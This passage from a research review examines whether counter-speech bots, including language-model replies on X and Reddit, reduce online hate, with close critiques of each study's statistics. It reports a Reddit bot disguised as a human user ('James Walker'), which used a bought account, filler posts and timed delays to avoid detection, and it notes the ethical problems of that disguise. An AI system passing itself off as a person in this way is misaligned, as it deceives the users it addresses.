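An invented example shows how strong this illusion could be. Suppose 100 of the thousand posts come from people whose toxicity will rise by 0.10 over three months whatever happens, and the other 900 come from people who will not change. Users dislike half of the posts in the first group, because they are nastier, and 5 percent of those in the second. The disliked posts then include 50 from the first group and 45 from the second, so the average rise after a dislike is 50 × 0.10 / 95, or about 0.053. The average rise for the other 905 posts is 50 × 0.10 / 905, or about 0.006. Toxicity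 would seem to rise nearly ten times as much after a dislike, even though the dislikes had no effect.

The drops in hatefulness after likes and after silence may also have a mundane cause. The researchers started from hateful posts, and people selected at a hateful moment will usually be milder later. To measure the effect of a dislike, the researchers would need to use accounts they controlled to dislike a random half of such posts and leave the rest alone.

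Still, the finding may be partly true. A dislike shows that someone objects but not why, and on Gab it may look like an attack from an outsider. The backfires in the experiments are less certain but also support the finding. They followed a reprimand from a Black account with few followers and plain criticism of users surrounded by others who posted the same hate. Gennaro and colleagues suggest that counter-speech may work partly by depriving hateful users of likes. Yang and colleagues' results fit poorly with that idea, because likes on Gab were followed by less hate.

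### How far the accounts were bots

Most of these accounts barely qualify as bots. Munger used software to find tweets that contained the slur and score the users who posted them for offensiveness. His accounts also posted harmless remarks from a prepared list to look real, but he read each user's profile and conversations before replying. Hangartner and colleagues call theirs "human-controlled" bots. They used software to pick out the most negative tweets and then classified them by hand, finding 65 to 115 xenophobic ones a day. For the later experiment, a classifier ranked the tweets before people reviewed them, and people again ran the six accounts. Siegel and Badaan describe Mohammed Ahmed as a sockpuppet, a false identity that a real person controls.

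The human screening probably improved the results, because a program that reprimanded friends for harmless jokes would annoy people who had done nothing wrong. Munger had planned a parallel experiment on abuse of women but abandoned it because so many people used his search terms as endearments that he couldn't pick out the real harassment. Later researchers automated more of the work, using a disguised bot on Reddit and replies written by language models.

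In all four experiments, each person also received only one reply. Hangartner and colleagues recommend testing repeated messages, which a working bot would send. Further reprimands might reinforce the first, or the user might block the account.

None of the researchers told recipients at the time that they were part of an experiment. Munger did not debrief his subjects afterwards either, because he thought the risk of revealing his identity to people with a record of harassment outweighed the benefit. Only three of his 242 subjects accused an account of being a bot. He thought a reprimand would have less effect if the recipient suspected it came from a bot, so a bot that announces itself may achieve less than these accounts did.

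## A disguised bot that answered aggressive Reddit users

On Twitter, people chose whom the accounts would reprimand. In *Artificial intelligence against hate* (Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues, 2021), software chose the targets and wrote and posted the replies. For about six months in 2019, the bot monitored two subreddits, which are separately moderated forums on Reddit: r/MensRights, where mostly men discuss their legal rights and alleged discrimination by women, and r/TooAfraidToAsk. Whenever the bot detected a personal attack, it replied to the attacker. This is the most direct test of the "good" bot that Albadi and colleagues had in mind, although it targeted insults rather than religious hatred.

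### A bot called James Walker

The researchers bought an account with an existing posting history and more than 500 karma points, Reddit's score for how well other users have received someone's posts. The account had a man's name, to suit r/MensRights. One of the researchers used it to post a couple of ordinary comments a day in other subreddits, on topics such as jazz albums and octopus habits, so that anyone who checked the profile would see more than requests to be polite. The bot waited three to six minutes before each reply, because an instant answer might have revealed that it was a bot.

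The disguise raises ethical problems of its own. Tempska, in *AI Policy and Practice*, calls the bot James Walker and reports that users took eight months to expose it. Before then, some thanked it in private messages and others called it a hippie. It was also nominated to moderate r/MensRights.

Samurai Labs, a Polish company where Tempska works, built the software that detected the attacks. According to *Personal attacks on Reddit*, the company defines a personal attack as an abusive remark about a person rather than about their argument. The software combines machine learning with handwritten rules about language. It should recognise, for example, that "I can't believe he said you are an idiot" reports an insult without making one. The company picked the 43 most precise of its 390 detection models and ran them on 477,851 comments from the two subreddits. Human checkers agreed with about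 93 percent of the attacks the models flagged, so about seven in every hundred replies would have gone to someone who hadn't attacked anyone.

Strict models miss more attacks. In a different sample, the company's system found 709 of 957 attacks (74 percent), and the 43 models alone would presumably have found fewer. Tempska accepts these misses on the grounds that wrongly accused users would have been angry and would quickly have exposed the bot.

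The software assembled each reply from interchangeable phrases, starting with a friendly introduction. The rest of the reply was one of three types:

- Disapproval expressed some understanding and then objected, as in "let's try to express our points without hurtful language".
- Abstract norms praised a virtue, as in "capability to imagine a different point of view is a wonderful quality".
- Empathy drew attention to the target, as in a reminder that there are "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the screen".

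Bilewicz and colleagues meant the disapproving message to convey a descriptive norm (what others do) and the abstract message to convey an injunctive one (what others approve of). But a fellow user's objection also mainly conveys an injunctive norm. Only some versions of the disapproving message, such as one saying that most people in the forum avoid hurtful language, described what others do. The study therefore can't settle the question from the German forums of whether people follow descriptive norms more than injunctive ones.

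### One fewer attack in 170 comments

The researchers analysed 454 users who had received a reply and a control group of 437 users from other subreddits who had not. For the control group, they picked a random moment to stand in for the reply. Everyone had posted at least 30 comments in the 60 days before the reply or the random moment, including at least one attack. The researchers compared the share of each person's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and the 60 days after.

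| Reply | Users | Attacks before | Attacks after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% | −0.6 |
| Abstract norms | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% | −0.7 |
| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% | −0.5 |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% | +0.1 |

All three groups that received replies improved significantly more than the control group (p < 0.001 for disapproval and for norms, p = 0.023 for empathy). The effects of the three messages did not differ significantly (p = 0.68).

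After disapproval, the rate of attacks fell by about a quarter, which is 0.6 fewer attacks per hundred comments, or one fewer in about 170. Someone who posted one comment every two days, the minimum rate the researchers accepted, would take 11 months to write 170 comments. Nobody reading that person's comments would notice the difference, though it could add up across a busy forum.

### Would the attacks have fallen anyway?

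People whom researchers select at a bad moment, like the hateful posters on Gab, usually behave better later, even if no one intervenes. This is called regression to the mean, and it can make a useless remedy given at such a moment look effective.

The bot always replied within minutes of an attack, and the 60-day "before" period ended at its reply. Bilewicz and colleagues do not mention leaving out the attack that triggered the reply, so they probably counted it in that period. For the control group, the random moments used in place of a reply did not have to follow an attack.

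An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone posts 170 comments every 60 days, and an average of three are attacks, made at random times. A 60-day window that ends at a random moment contains three attacks on average, but one that ends just after an attack contains that attack plus an average of three others. The person's measured attack rate would fall from 2.4 percent of comments (4 in 170) to 1.8 percent (3 in 170) even though their behavior never changed. That is almost exactly the fall after the disapproval message. The control group would hardly change, because requiring at least one earlier attack raises its average only from 3 to about 3.2.

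The example depends on 170 comments, and the researchers don't report how much their users typically posted. The artificial fall would be larger for users who posted less and smaller for those who posted more.

The size of any regression to the mean also depends on which reply the researchers measured from when someone received several, which they don't specify. If they used the reply to the first attack after the bot began watching, the person had made no detected attacks between the start of monitoring and that one, which would roughly cancel out the extra attack that triggered the reply. Regression to the mean could therefore explain nearly all of the fall or very little of it. The similar results for the three messages don't settle this, because a timing artefact and a real benefit from any calm reply would both produce them. Withholding the reply from a random half of the attackers,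 much as Munger did with his control group, would have removed the doubt.

The researchers also kept only users who commented at least as much after the reply as before it. This excluded anyone who commented less because the reply embarrassed or annoyed them, or because a moderator banned them. The rule also makes the percentage of comments that are attacks more likely to fall. Someone who makes four attacks in 170 comments and then four in 235 goes from 2.4 to 1.7 percent, although the number of attacks is the same. Because the same rule applied to the control group, this effect could explain the result only if the bot's targets increased their commenting by more than the controls did.

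The groups that received the three messages had 208, 141 and 105 people, a split that would almost never occur if the bot had picked each message with equal probability. Perhaps the bot sent some messages more often than others. But if the empathy message made more people go quiet, the activity rule would have removed them, and the message would look more effective than it was.

Finally, the control group came from other subreddits, so anything else that calmed the two forums during those months, such as stricter moderation, would look like an effect of the bot. Bilewicz and colleagues acknowledge this and call their study a quasi-experiment, meaning that users were not randomly assigned to receive replies.

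Tempska's figures for all of r/MensRights avoid some of these problems because they count every comment and don't depend on how the researchers picked users.

| Period in 2019 | Comments | Personal attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March, before the bot | 132,086 | 1,192 | 0.90% |
| April and May | 88,064 | 755 | 0.86% |
| June to September | 168,740 | 1,239 | 0.73% |

The share of comments that were attacks fell by 19 percent, or about one fewer attack per 600 comments. With so many comments, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and regression to the mean is a less likely explanation than it was for individual users. But this compares a single forum before and after a change, and attacks may have fallen for other reasons. Bilewicz and colleagues report that a comparison with similar subreddits supports their result, which makes a forum-wide effect more plausible but doesn't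 establish it.

### What the detector counted

The study's title refers to hate, but the researchers measured personal attacks. According to *Personal attacks on Reddit*, the company chose the 43 strict models from those that detect abuse of the person being addressed. "You're an idiot" would count, but a comment saying that women are parasites probably would not, although only the second is hate speech. This matters on a forum like r/MensRights, where users could stop insulting one another and still demean women. Someone might also learn to insult people in ways the models miss.

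Four of the seven researchers worked for Samurai Labs, which owns the detector and had an interest in showing that it could be useful. The same detector triggered the replies and measured their effect, so any aggression it missed got no reply and wasn't counted in the results. Poland's National Science Centre, a public body, funded the work, and the researchers offer their data on request.

In Science in Poland's *Best way to deal with online hate is ‘be polite’*, Bilewicz says that haters rarely meet someone who disapproves of them politely, and that a calm objection can make them reflect. The experiment did not test whether polite replies work better than rude ones, since the bot never sent a rude reply, and it did not measure whether anyone reflected.

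### Later trials on Reddit

Samurai Labs later compared the bot with human volunteers. Tempska's presentation describes a field experiment with a control group and two kinds of message, empathy and norms, over three two-month periods. The company expected people to write more creative replies and understand the context better, and thought that people and machines might do best together. It chose repeat offenders who made at least one attack a week. This should reduce the timing problem, because one extra attack matters less for someone who makes eight or nine in two months.

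The company later used similar methods to detect possibly suicidal posts on Reddit. According to company figures reported by TIME, its software found more than 25,000 between January and November 2023. This time a person decided whether to send each message, and about 10 percent of recipients contacted a helpline. Contacting a helpline is a much easier measure of success than a lasting change in how people talk to strangers, and the 10 percent figure has no comparison group.

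*Taming Toxic Talk*, in which chatbots discussed people's toxic comments with them, is a randomised test on Reddit of the kind Bilewicz and colleagues recommended, though with a different sort of bot. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers invited 7,393 users whose toxic comments had been removed from seven subreddits. Of the 893 who agreed to talk, the researchers randomly assigned 553 to a conversation with a language model that openly said it was a bot, and 340 to a control group that had no conversation. Everyone had just posted a toxic comment, so regression to the mean should have affected both groups alike.

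Over the next four weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in how toxic their comments were, how much they posted, or how many of their comments moderators removed. Some of the conversations had still seemed promising. After the researchers made the bots more casual and less focused on the offending comment, the share of conversations showing some self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 percent, and the share with hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent. People who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to be hostile to the bot, so the bots may have had their best conversations with the people who had the least to change.

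In the second and larger of the trial's two waves, the effect of conversations with the open bot on the share of toxic comments probably lay between a fall of about 0.15 SD and a rise of about 0.20 SD. The disguised bot's disapproval message produced a fall of about 0.3 SD, calculated from the published test. The trial should have detected an effect that large, but a small benefit, like the 0.10 SD that Hangartner and colleagues estimated for empathy on Twitter, remains possible.

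Several differences between the trials could explain the gap in results. James Walker passed for a person and objected in public. The open bots wrote privately to people who had agreed to talk, and moderators had already acted against everyone in that trial, so a bot may have had less to add. But the disguised bot's apparent success comes from the study with the weaker design.

### Driving newcomers out of hate subreddits

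Bilewicz and colleagues measured the behavior of people who kept commenting. A reply might instead make people leave a hateful forum altogether, and the study's activity rule would have hidden much of that effect. In *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024) studied leaving directly, using replies that ordinary users wrote in 25 hate subreddits.

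The researchers looked at newcomers' first comments and matched each newcomer who had received a reply with a similar one who had not, based on account age, the comment's length and tone, and its position in the thread. They then divided the share of answered newcomers who later posted in another thread by the same share among unanswered ones, so a ratio of 1 means that the reply made no difference. The average ratio was 0.88 for hostile counter-speech, which attacked the newcomer, and about 1 for polite counter-speech. If half of the unanswered newcomers came back, for example, a ratio of 0.88 would mean that 44 percent of those who received a hostile reply did.

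This seems to contradict Bilewicz's advice. Keith Burghardt, one of the researchers, still advised against hostile replies, telling Lee (2024) in *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit* that hostility "could create flame wars". It might also push people toward more extreme forums.

The finding about politeness was weak because only about 31 percent of the replies that the researchers' main model labelled as counter-speech really were counter-speech. The polite counter-speech therefore probably included many friendly replies from fellow members, which would hide a real effect. A stricter model gave similar results, but it was right only about half the time.

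Hickey and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a 2026 revision, which extended the study to 104 hate subreddits and compared 16,513 matched sets of three newcomers. Counter-speech reduced the share who kept posting by about 2 percentage points. Toxic replies worked no better than civil ones and drew more toxic answers. The revision therefore removes most of the conflict with Bilewicz and colleagues' findings, along with the best argument for building a rude bot.

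Neither version randomised the replies. An especially offensive first comment may be more likely both to provoke counter-speech and to get its author banned, and matching on length and tone would not fully control for this.

Hostility also drives people out of ordinary forums. In the 2024 analysis, newcomers to non-hateful subreddits were less likely to return after a reply that attacked them. Urbaniak, Ptaszyński and colleagues, several of them Samurai Labs staff, found in *Personal attacks decrease user activity in social networking platforms* (2021) that Reddit users became less active after others attacked them. Regression to the mean may have exaggerated this drop too, since people probably receive more attacks in weeks when they post more.

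Hateful forums also lose members through their own hostility. *No Love Among Haters* (2023) found that on most hateful subreddits, newcomers who received any reply were less likely to stay than similar newcomers who received none, while on other subreddits a reply made them more likely to stay. In simulations that removed attacks, toxicity and negativity from the first replies on hateful subreddits, more newcomers stayed. A bot that only made such a forum more courteous could therefore help it keep its members, and a researcher counting personal attacks would see that as a success.

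## Counter-speech written by a language model on X

The disguised Reddit bot built its replies from stock phrases, so they were all much alike. A language model can write a reply tailored to each hateful post. This might persuade better, since some people may not know why others find their words offensive. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested the idea on X in the summer of 2024. The tailored replies showed no clear advantage over messages written in advance, and on some measures they did worse.

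### Five groups of users

On weekdays between 7 June and 26 July 2024, the researchers searched X for terms including names and slurs for Jews, Muslims, Arabs and Roma. They picked out the hateful posts by hand, though some of the posts they answered were closer to political abuse, such as one calling Joe Biden a Nazi. They included only people who had written an original post and had posted at least five times in the past week, and left out likely bots.

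The researchers randomly assigned 2,778 users to five groups. They later dropped 99 users who had been suspended by X or had changed their privacy settings, and 15 who opted out after learning about the study. That left 2,664 users, or about 530 per group if the groups were equal in size.

One group received no reply. Two groups received a fixed message, which the researchers chose at random from five versions. The fixed empathy messages reminded people that "there's a human with feelings behind every screen", and the fixed warnings said that posts are permanent and that employers and relatives may see them. Both followed the pattern of messages used by Hangartner and colleagues.

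For the other two groups, Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, wrote a reply of 30 to 40 words to each post. The researchers told it to stay respectful, explain why the post was harmful, and either show empathy with the targets or warn the author about personal and professional consequences. For example, it answered a two-word curse against Islam by writing that such speech can lead to violence against Muslims and damage the author's reputation.

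People ran the accounts and checked the tone of each reply before posting it. The accounts had unisex English names, were at least three months old and posted harmless remarks about things like sunsets. The experiment therefore tests machine-written replies from accounts that looked human, not replies from accounts identified as bots.

Two weeks later, the researchers checked whether each user had deleted the original post. They also collected up to 100 of the user's posts from those two weeks and counted the ones that a classifier labelled hateful. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of these posts and compared the average with that of the user's posts from the two weeks before the reply.

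| Group | Deleted the post | Hateful posts per user in two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Fixed warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The researchers then adjusted the comparisons for users' previous hatefulness and toxicity, number of followers and other characteristics. After adjustment, people who received a fixed warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than the control group (p = 0.022), a fall of about 11 percent. People who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received a fixed one (p = 0.032). Tailored empathy made people 2.9 percentage points less likely than the control group to delete their post (p = 0.0345). It also made their later posts 2.8 points more toxic than fixed empathy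 did (p = 0.048).

The toxicity result is the least reliable of these. Adjustment removed more than half of the unadjusted 6.75-point gap between the two empathy groups. The measure is also a relative change, which can be volatile at low scores. For example, a rise in someone's average score from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as a 100 percent increase in toxicity, although both scores are very low.

For someone who posts 50 times a day, the limit of 100 posts means that the count of hateful posts covers only the last two days of the fortnight. Munger found that more than half of the reduction in slurs came in the first week, so a short-lived effect on such heavy users would not appear in the count.

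### Backfire compared with what?

The tailored warnings did not clearly backfire when compared with the control group. Their recipients averaged 9.16 hateful posts against the control group's 9.07, and did slightly better after adjustment. The tailored warnings look bad only when compared with the fixed ones, and that difference would also appear if the fixed warnings helped and the tailored ones had no effect.

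Tailored empathy backfired in the strict sense, since deletions fell, but the language model probably did not cause the drop, because fixed empathy messages reduced deletions by almost as much, 2.6 points (p = 0.055). With about 530 users per group, the percentages correspond to roughly 38 deletions in the control group and about 20 in each empathy group, a difference of about 18 people in each case.

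This result is also the opposite of what Gennaro and colleagues found in their experiment, where asking senders to see a tweet from the target's side made deletions more common. The wording may explain part of the difference. The fixed empathy messages on X did not name the group under attack, and lines such as "Together, we can build a kinder world" are easy to ignore. But the tailored empathy replies also reduced deletions, and the published examples of them do mention Muslims, Jews and Irish people. Perhaps some people would have quietly deleted a post that nobody had answered, but left it up after a public appeal to avoid seeming to back down.

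### Eighteen comparisons

Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with no reply on three outcomes, making 12 comparisons. They also compared each tailored reply with its fixed counterpart on the same outcomes, making six more. If none of the replies had an effect, the 18 comparisons would produce 0.9 false positives on average (18 × 0.05), and at least one about 60 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60).

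Four of the 18 comparisons had p-values below 0.05. If the comparisons were independent, four or more would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so it would be wrong to dismiss all the results as noise. But the comparisons overlap, and both of the significant results for hateful posts involve the group that received fixed warnings. If that group happened to contain more people who were about to calm down anyway, it would look better than both the control group and the tailored-warning group, so one chance imbalance would produce two significant results.

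Statisticians have standard ways to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, which gives 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028. The smallest p-value among the 18 comparisons, 0.022, is about eight times larger. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it only limits the expected share of false findings among the results a researcher accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank:

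threshold for rank k = (k / 18) × 0.05

The fourth smallest p-value, 0.048, would have to be no larger than 0.011 to pass, and none of the others meets its threshold. The results pass only if a reader accepts an expected false-positive share of up to 20 percent. The threshold for the fifth smallest p-value is then 0.0556, so the four results and the drop in deletions after fixed empathy all pass. The experiment therefore probably detected at least one real effect, but it does not show which effects are real.

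The researchers also tested whether the replies worked differently on people who pay for X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes. Subscribers who received tailored empathy replies later posted more hate than non-subscribers who received the same kind of reply (p = 0.012), and their posts were more toxic (p = 0.024). These tests add to the total number run, so some would be significant by chance. In this analysis, tailored and fixed warnings no longer differed significantly in their effect on hateful posts (p = 0.107).

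Even the best result for counter-speech, from fixed warnings, is imprecise, with an approximate 95 percent interval of 0.15 to 1.9 fewer hateful posts per user. The estimate's standard error is about 0.45 posts, so the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was about 1.3 posts or more (2.8 × 0.45). A significant result below that size is probably exaggerated, so the true benefit of a fixed warning is probably less than one post per user.

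Bär and colleagues may have missed small benefits. They thought this unlikely because they had more users than the earlier experiments, but they divided those users into five groups. If empathy reduced hateful posts by 0.10 SD, as Hangartner and colleagues estimated, a comparison of 530 users with 530 others would detect it only a little over a third of the time. Adjusting for users' past behaviour improves that chance, but the researchers do not report by how much.

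The two experiments also found different kinds of message effective. Hangartner and colleagues found that empathy reduced hate and warnings had no consistent effect, whereas on X in 2024 only the fixed warnings reduced it. Both findings could be right, since the messages were not identical, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why tailored replies might do worse

Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile since the earlier experiments, so people expect fewer repercussions for posting hate. The rise in hateful posts that Hickey and colleagues measured around Musk's purchase is consistent with this. Greater hostility could explain why most of the replies achieved little. It can't by itself explain why fixed warnings did better than tailored ones, because both groups used X in the same weeks.

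Their other explanation is that people can often recognise a language model's writing, particularly when it is tailored to them, and feel deceived or resent a machine's show of empathy. Obermaier, Buerger and Frischlich also warn in *The role of AI in Counterspeech* that counter-speech from AI may seem impersonal, manipulative or inauthentic. All three published sample warnings use the phrase "professional reputation", which makes the explanation plausible. But the researchers did not ask recipients who they thought had written the replies, so it remains a guess.

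The fixed and tailored warnings also differed in content. The fixed ones focus on the reader's own interests, such as jobs and relationships. The model also had instructions to explain why the post was harmful, so its sample warnings open with a rebuke and then turn to the reader's interests. A person who stops reading at the rebuke never reaches the warning. However, 500 people in an online survey recognised the model's messages as warnings as often as they did messages written by people.

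The comparison can't isolate the effect of tailoring replies to the post, because the two sets of replies also differed in who wrote them and in what they said. To separate these effects, researchers would need people to write some tailored replies and a model to write some generic ones.

Models have also improved a lot since Llama 3. The researchers tried GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, and saw no difference in the quality of the replies. A newer model may write replies that sound less formulaic, which would help if the style put recipients off, but would help less if they did not want a stranger to correct them.

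### Replies that raters prefer

A newer study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In it, versions of Llama 2 answered 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about US politics. The basic version received only the toxic comment. Others also received the preceding messages in the thread or ten of the user's earlier comments, and some had extra training on Reddit conversations or on collections of counter-speech. Nearly 4,800 crowd workers then rated sample replies from seven versions.

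Raters who saw only the comment and the reply preferred the version that was given both the thread and the user's earlier comments. They rated its replies as more suitable than the basic version's and more likely to persuade the comment's author. Raters who also saw the background to the exchange rated replies from the version given only the thread as significantly more likely to persuade the author. The four versions with extra training scored worse than the basic version on nearly everything except sounding human.

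The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they define their terms differently. Cima and colleagues call a reply generic if the model writes it after seeing only the toxic comment, whereas Bär and colleagues call such a reply contextualised. Cima and colleagues did not test messages written in advance, so their results support giving a model more context but can't show that a tailored reply works better than a fixed one.

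Raters thought the versions without extra training sounded the most artificial, yet judged their replies the most suitable and persuasive, which is evidence against the idea that machine-like writing makes counter-speech fail. The versions with extra training often wrote replies that didn't ask people to behave better. In one of them, 91 percent of replies contained no appeal to a norm and no direct instruction to the post's author, so they read like more comments in the same argument. That version had ranked among the best on automatic measures such as word overlap, so a developer who relied on those measures might have chosen it.

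However, the raters had not written the toxic comments themselves, so they were judging whether a reply would persuade somebody else. They also agreed poorly with one another about which replies were better. A polished reply may impress a paid rater but annoy the person it corrects. Cima and colleagues make the same distinction and cite the X experiment as a reason for caution.

Longer conversations can apparently change beliefs. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a study supported by ADL, an American organisation against antisemitism. Fact-based dialogues with a chatbot lastingly reduced belief in these conspiracy theories and made people more favourable toward Jews. The finding is relevant to the part of Albadi and colleagues' question about prejudice, but it concerns beliefs rather than what people post. A single reply on X also gives a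 model far less room to argue.

### Can a model tell a good reply from a bad one?

A model could write several replies to each post and send the one least likely to provoke its author, but this requires predicting the author's reaction. In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 5,723 cases on Reddit in which a user answered a hateful comment with counter-speech and the conversation continued. The hateful commenter did not return to the conversation in 33 percent of cases, returned without further hate in 47 percent, and returned with more hate in 20 percent.

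The researchers trained models to predict which of these outcomes would happen and measured them with the F1 score, which combines how often a model's predictions are right with the share of actual cases it finds (1 is perfect). The best model, a small one trained for the task, scored 0.77. Always guessing the most common outcome scored 0.31. A small version of Llama 3 scored 0.33 without training for the task and 0.46 with it, so a model that can write counter-speech can't necessarily predict the response.

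Even the best model may be less useful for choosing replies than its score suggests. It scored 0.73 when given only the hateful comment, and adding the reply raised the score by just 0.04. Much of what it predicted may therefore depend on the person and the comment, which a bot can't change. Song and colleagues found that aggressive replies were more often followed by a hateful return, and respectful replies by a milder one. But vicious comments probably attract angrier replies, so this doesn't establish that a respectful reply calms people down.

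Developers could also ask language models to grade replies, which would spare people from reading hate. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, compared the judgments of 12 openly available models with expert ratings of 1,400 replies written by people. The best agreement on individual replies was a weighted kappa of only 0.19, where 1 is full agreement. No model beat random guessing at judging whether an individual reply was fit to post without editing.

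The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. When they compared pairs of replies for coherence, two of them reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other, while neither exceeded about 0.21 with the experts. If several models approve a reply, that may only mean that they judge replies in similar ways.

The experts gave half of the replies the lowest mark for fitness to post. Kappa can be low when most marks fall at one end of the scale, which may make the models look worse than they are. Alali and colleagues also left out closed models, and they cite earlier work in which GPT-4 matched expert ratings better than open models did. A newer model might therefore match the experts' ratings well, but researchers would still have to test whether the replies that experts prefer lead anyone to post less hate.

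As a first check, raters could score the roughly 1,060 tailored replies in Bär and colleagues' experiment, and researchers could see whether people who received the highest-scoring replies went on to post less hate. Any link would only be a correlation, because the model wrote each reply to fit the post and might well have written better replies to milder posts.

A new field experiment would give a firmer answer. In July 2026 Cima and colleagues still treated the 2024 experiment on X as the closest field test and called for more field studies. The trial of openly labelled chatbots on Reddit ended in April 2024, so neither result shows what current models can do. A new experiment would also need many more users to detect a difference between tailored and fixed replies. The standard error for the two kinds of warning was about 0.39 hateful posts per user. An 80 percent chance of detecting a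 difference of half a post would require a standard error of about 0.18 (0.5 / 2.8), and therefore nearly five times as many users, or about 2,600 in each group.

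## Effects on bystanders and across a network

The field experiments on Twitter, Reddit and X mostly tracked the people who posted the hate. But many more people read a hateful post than write one, and these bystanders choose whether to like it, share it or object to it. They matter most if the aim is to change what people believe is acceptable.

Suppose 500 people read a hateful post and a bot's reply to it, and each writes an average of 0.1 hateful posts a month. If the reply lowered that rate by 3 percent, it would prevent 1.5 hateful posts a month, slightly more than the 1.3 that Hangartner and colleagues estimated for each author they answered with empathy. If the reply annoyed the readers and raised their rate by 3 percent, the increase would more than cancel out the reduction in the author's own hateful posts. An experiment that follows only authors can't tell these two cases apart.

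### A bot that answers for the platform

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, studied how onlookers react to a bot that is openly identified as one. They built an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and added Civilbot, a bot tagged as the platform's own. The hate came from 27 real Zhihu posts about gender, race, region and occupation. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the bot's replies in advance in eight styles, each combining a question or a statement, a friendly or a sharp tone, and an appeal to reason or to emotion. Reasoned replies corrected false claims or gave facts, while emotional ones condemned the post's author or expressed solidarity with the target.

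The 52 participants were 18 to 27 years old, and nearly all were university students. The researchers chose active social media users who were interested in such subjects but rarely argued with hateful users and did not endorse hate. Each participant picked eight questions to read, and Civilbot replied in a different style under each. For each question, participants read some neutral answers and a hateful one, then rated how confident they felt about countering the hateful answer and how willing they were to take part. They rated both again after seeing Civilbot's reply.

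Participants found the bot fairly credible (3.33 out of 5) but its reasons weak (2.84). They rated reasoned replies higher than emotional ones, by about 0.4 SD for argument quality and 0.5 SD for how much they accepted the argument. The advantage in quality was largest when the tone was friendly (about 0.7 SD) and could have been due to chance when the tone was sharp. In interviews, some participants objected to software saying that it stood with a group of people, and one called it "just a void machine".

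People were not clearly more willing to speak up when ratings were better. None of the three choices significantly affected confidence and willingness, although with 208 ratings on each side of a comparison, only a difference of about 0.27 SD or more could be reliably detected. Wang and colleagues report a modest overall rise in confidence and willingness after the bot's replies. They had no comparison group that saw the hate without a reply, or with a reply from a person, so the rise may come from asking people the same questions twice within a few minutes.

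The interviews suggest why the average moved so little. Participants described four reactions, which pull in opposite directions:

- **Guidance.** A good reply gave some people something to build on. After the bot answered a post calling Koreans stingy and arrogant, one participant thought of examples to use in a reply of their own.
- **Substitution.** A good reply made others feel that they no longer needed to act. Many said they would like the bot's comment rather than risk an argument.
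- **Discouragement.** A poor reply lowered some people's confidence. One reasoned that the AI knew the subject better and had still done badly.
- **Provocation.** A poor reply annoyed others into writing a better one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad reply provoked people who were confident about arguing and led those who were not to give up. Developers can't make much use of this, because it would mean writing bad replies on purpose. A more serious problem may be that a platform's bot could replace objections from ordinary users. If it replaces ten of them, later readers see one official notice and fewer signs of what other people think. Likes on the bot's comment could make up for some of the loss, but the researchers had removed like counts from the site to avoid giving participants hints about the norm.

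These are also people's own accounts of what influenced them, given to a researcher who had been present during the test. One participant admitted to staying silent because of the lack of privacy. The researchers had also screened out anyone who endorsed hate, so the study provides no evidence about readers who half agreed with the hateful post, whose beliefs a tolerant bot would most need to change.

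### Whether one objection leads to another

Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, tested whether seeing counter-speech makes people more likely to object. In July 2022 they recruited 250 adults in the UK and analysed the answers of 246. Everyone saw a screenshot of a tweet with an anti-Chinese reply. Four groups also saw a third person respond to the racist by trying to educate them, calling on others to step in, changing the subject or insulting them. A control group saw no response. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to take each of eight actions, such as reporting the racist reply, comforting its target or sharing it.

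Only one of the nine effects the researchers predicted appeared. People who saw someone change the subject were more inclined to ignore the hate and keep browsing (4.16 against 3.62 in the control group, p = 0.007). This result would narrowly miss significance after a correction for all nine tests, which would lower the threshold to about 0.0056 (0.05 / 9).

The educational reply may have had a similar effect, but the researchers did not test for it. People who saw that reply averaged 4.10 for ignoring the hate, and the p-value for the gap, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, is about 0.02. The gap could be due to chance, but it would fit with some Civilbot participants feeling excused once someone else had replied.

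With about 50 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more, several times the size of most effects in the Twitter experiments. Almost half the participants were Chinese, so they belonged to the group under attack and were not typical bystanders.

Participants may also have overstated how well they would behave. Jia and Schumann reminded them that their answers were confidential and asked all the questions again. People then said they were more likely to try to educate the racist and less likely to post something similar to the racist's view. The researchers took this shift as a sign that the reminder had worked, but if people had first given socially acceptable answers, greater honesty should have moved them the other way.

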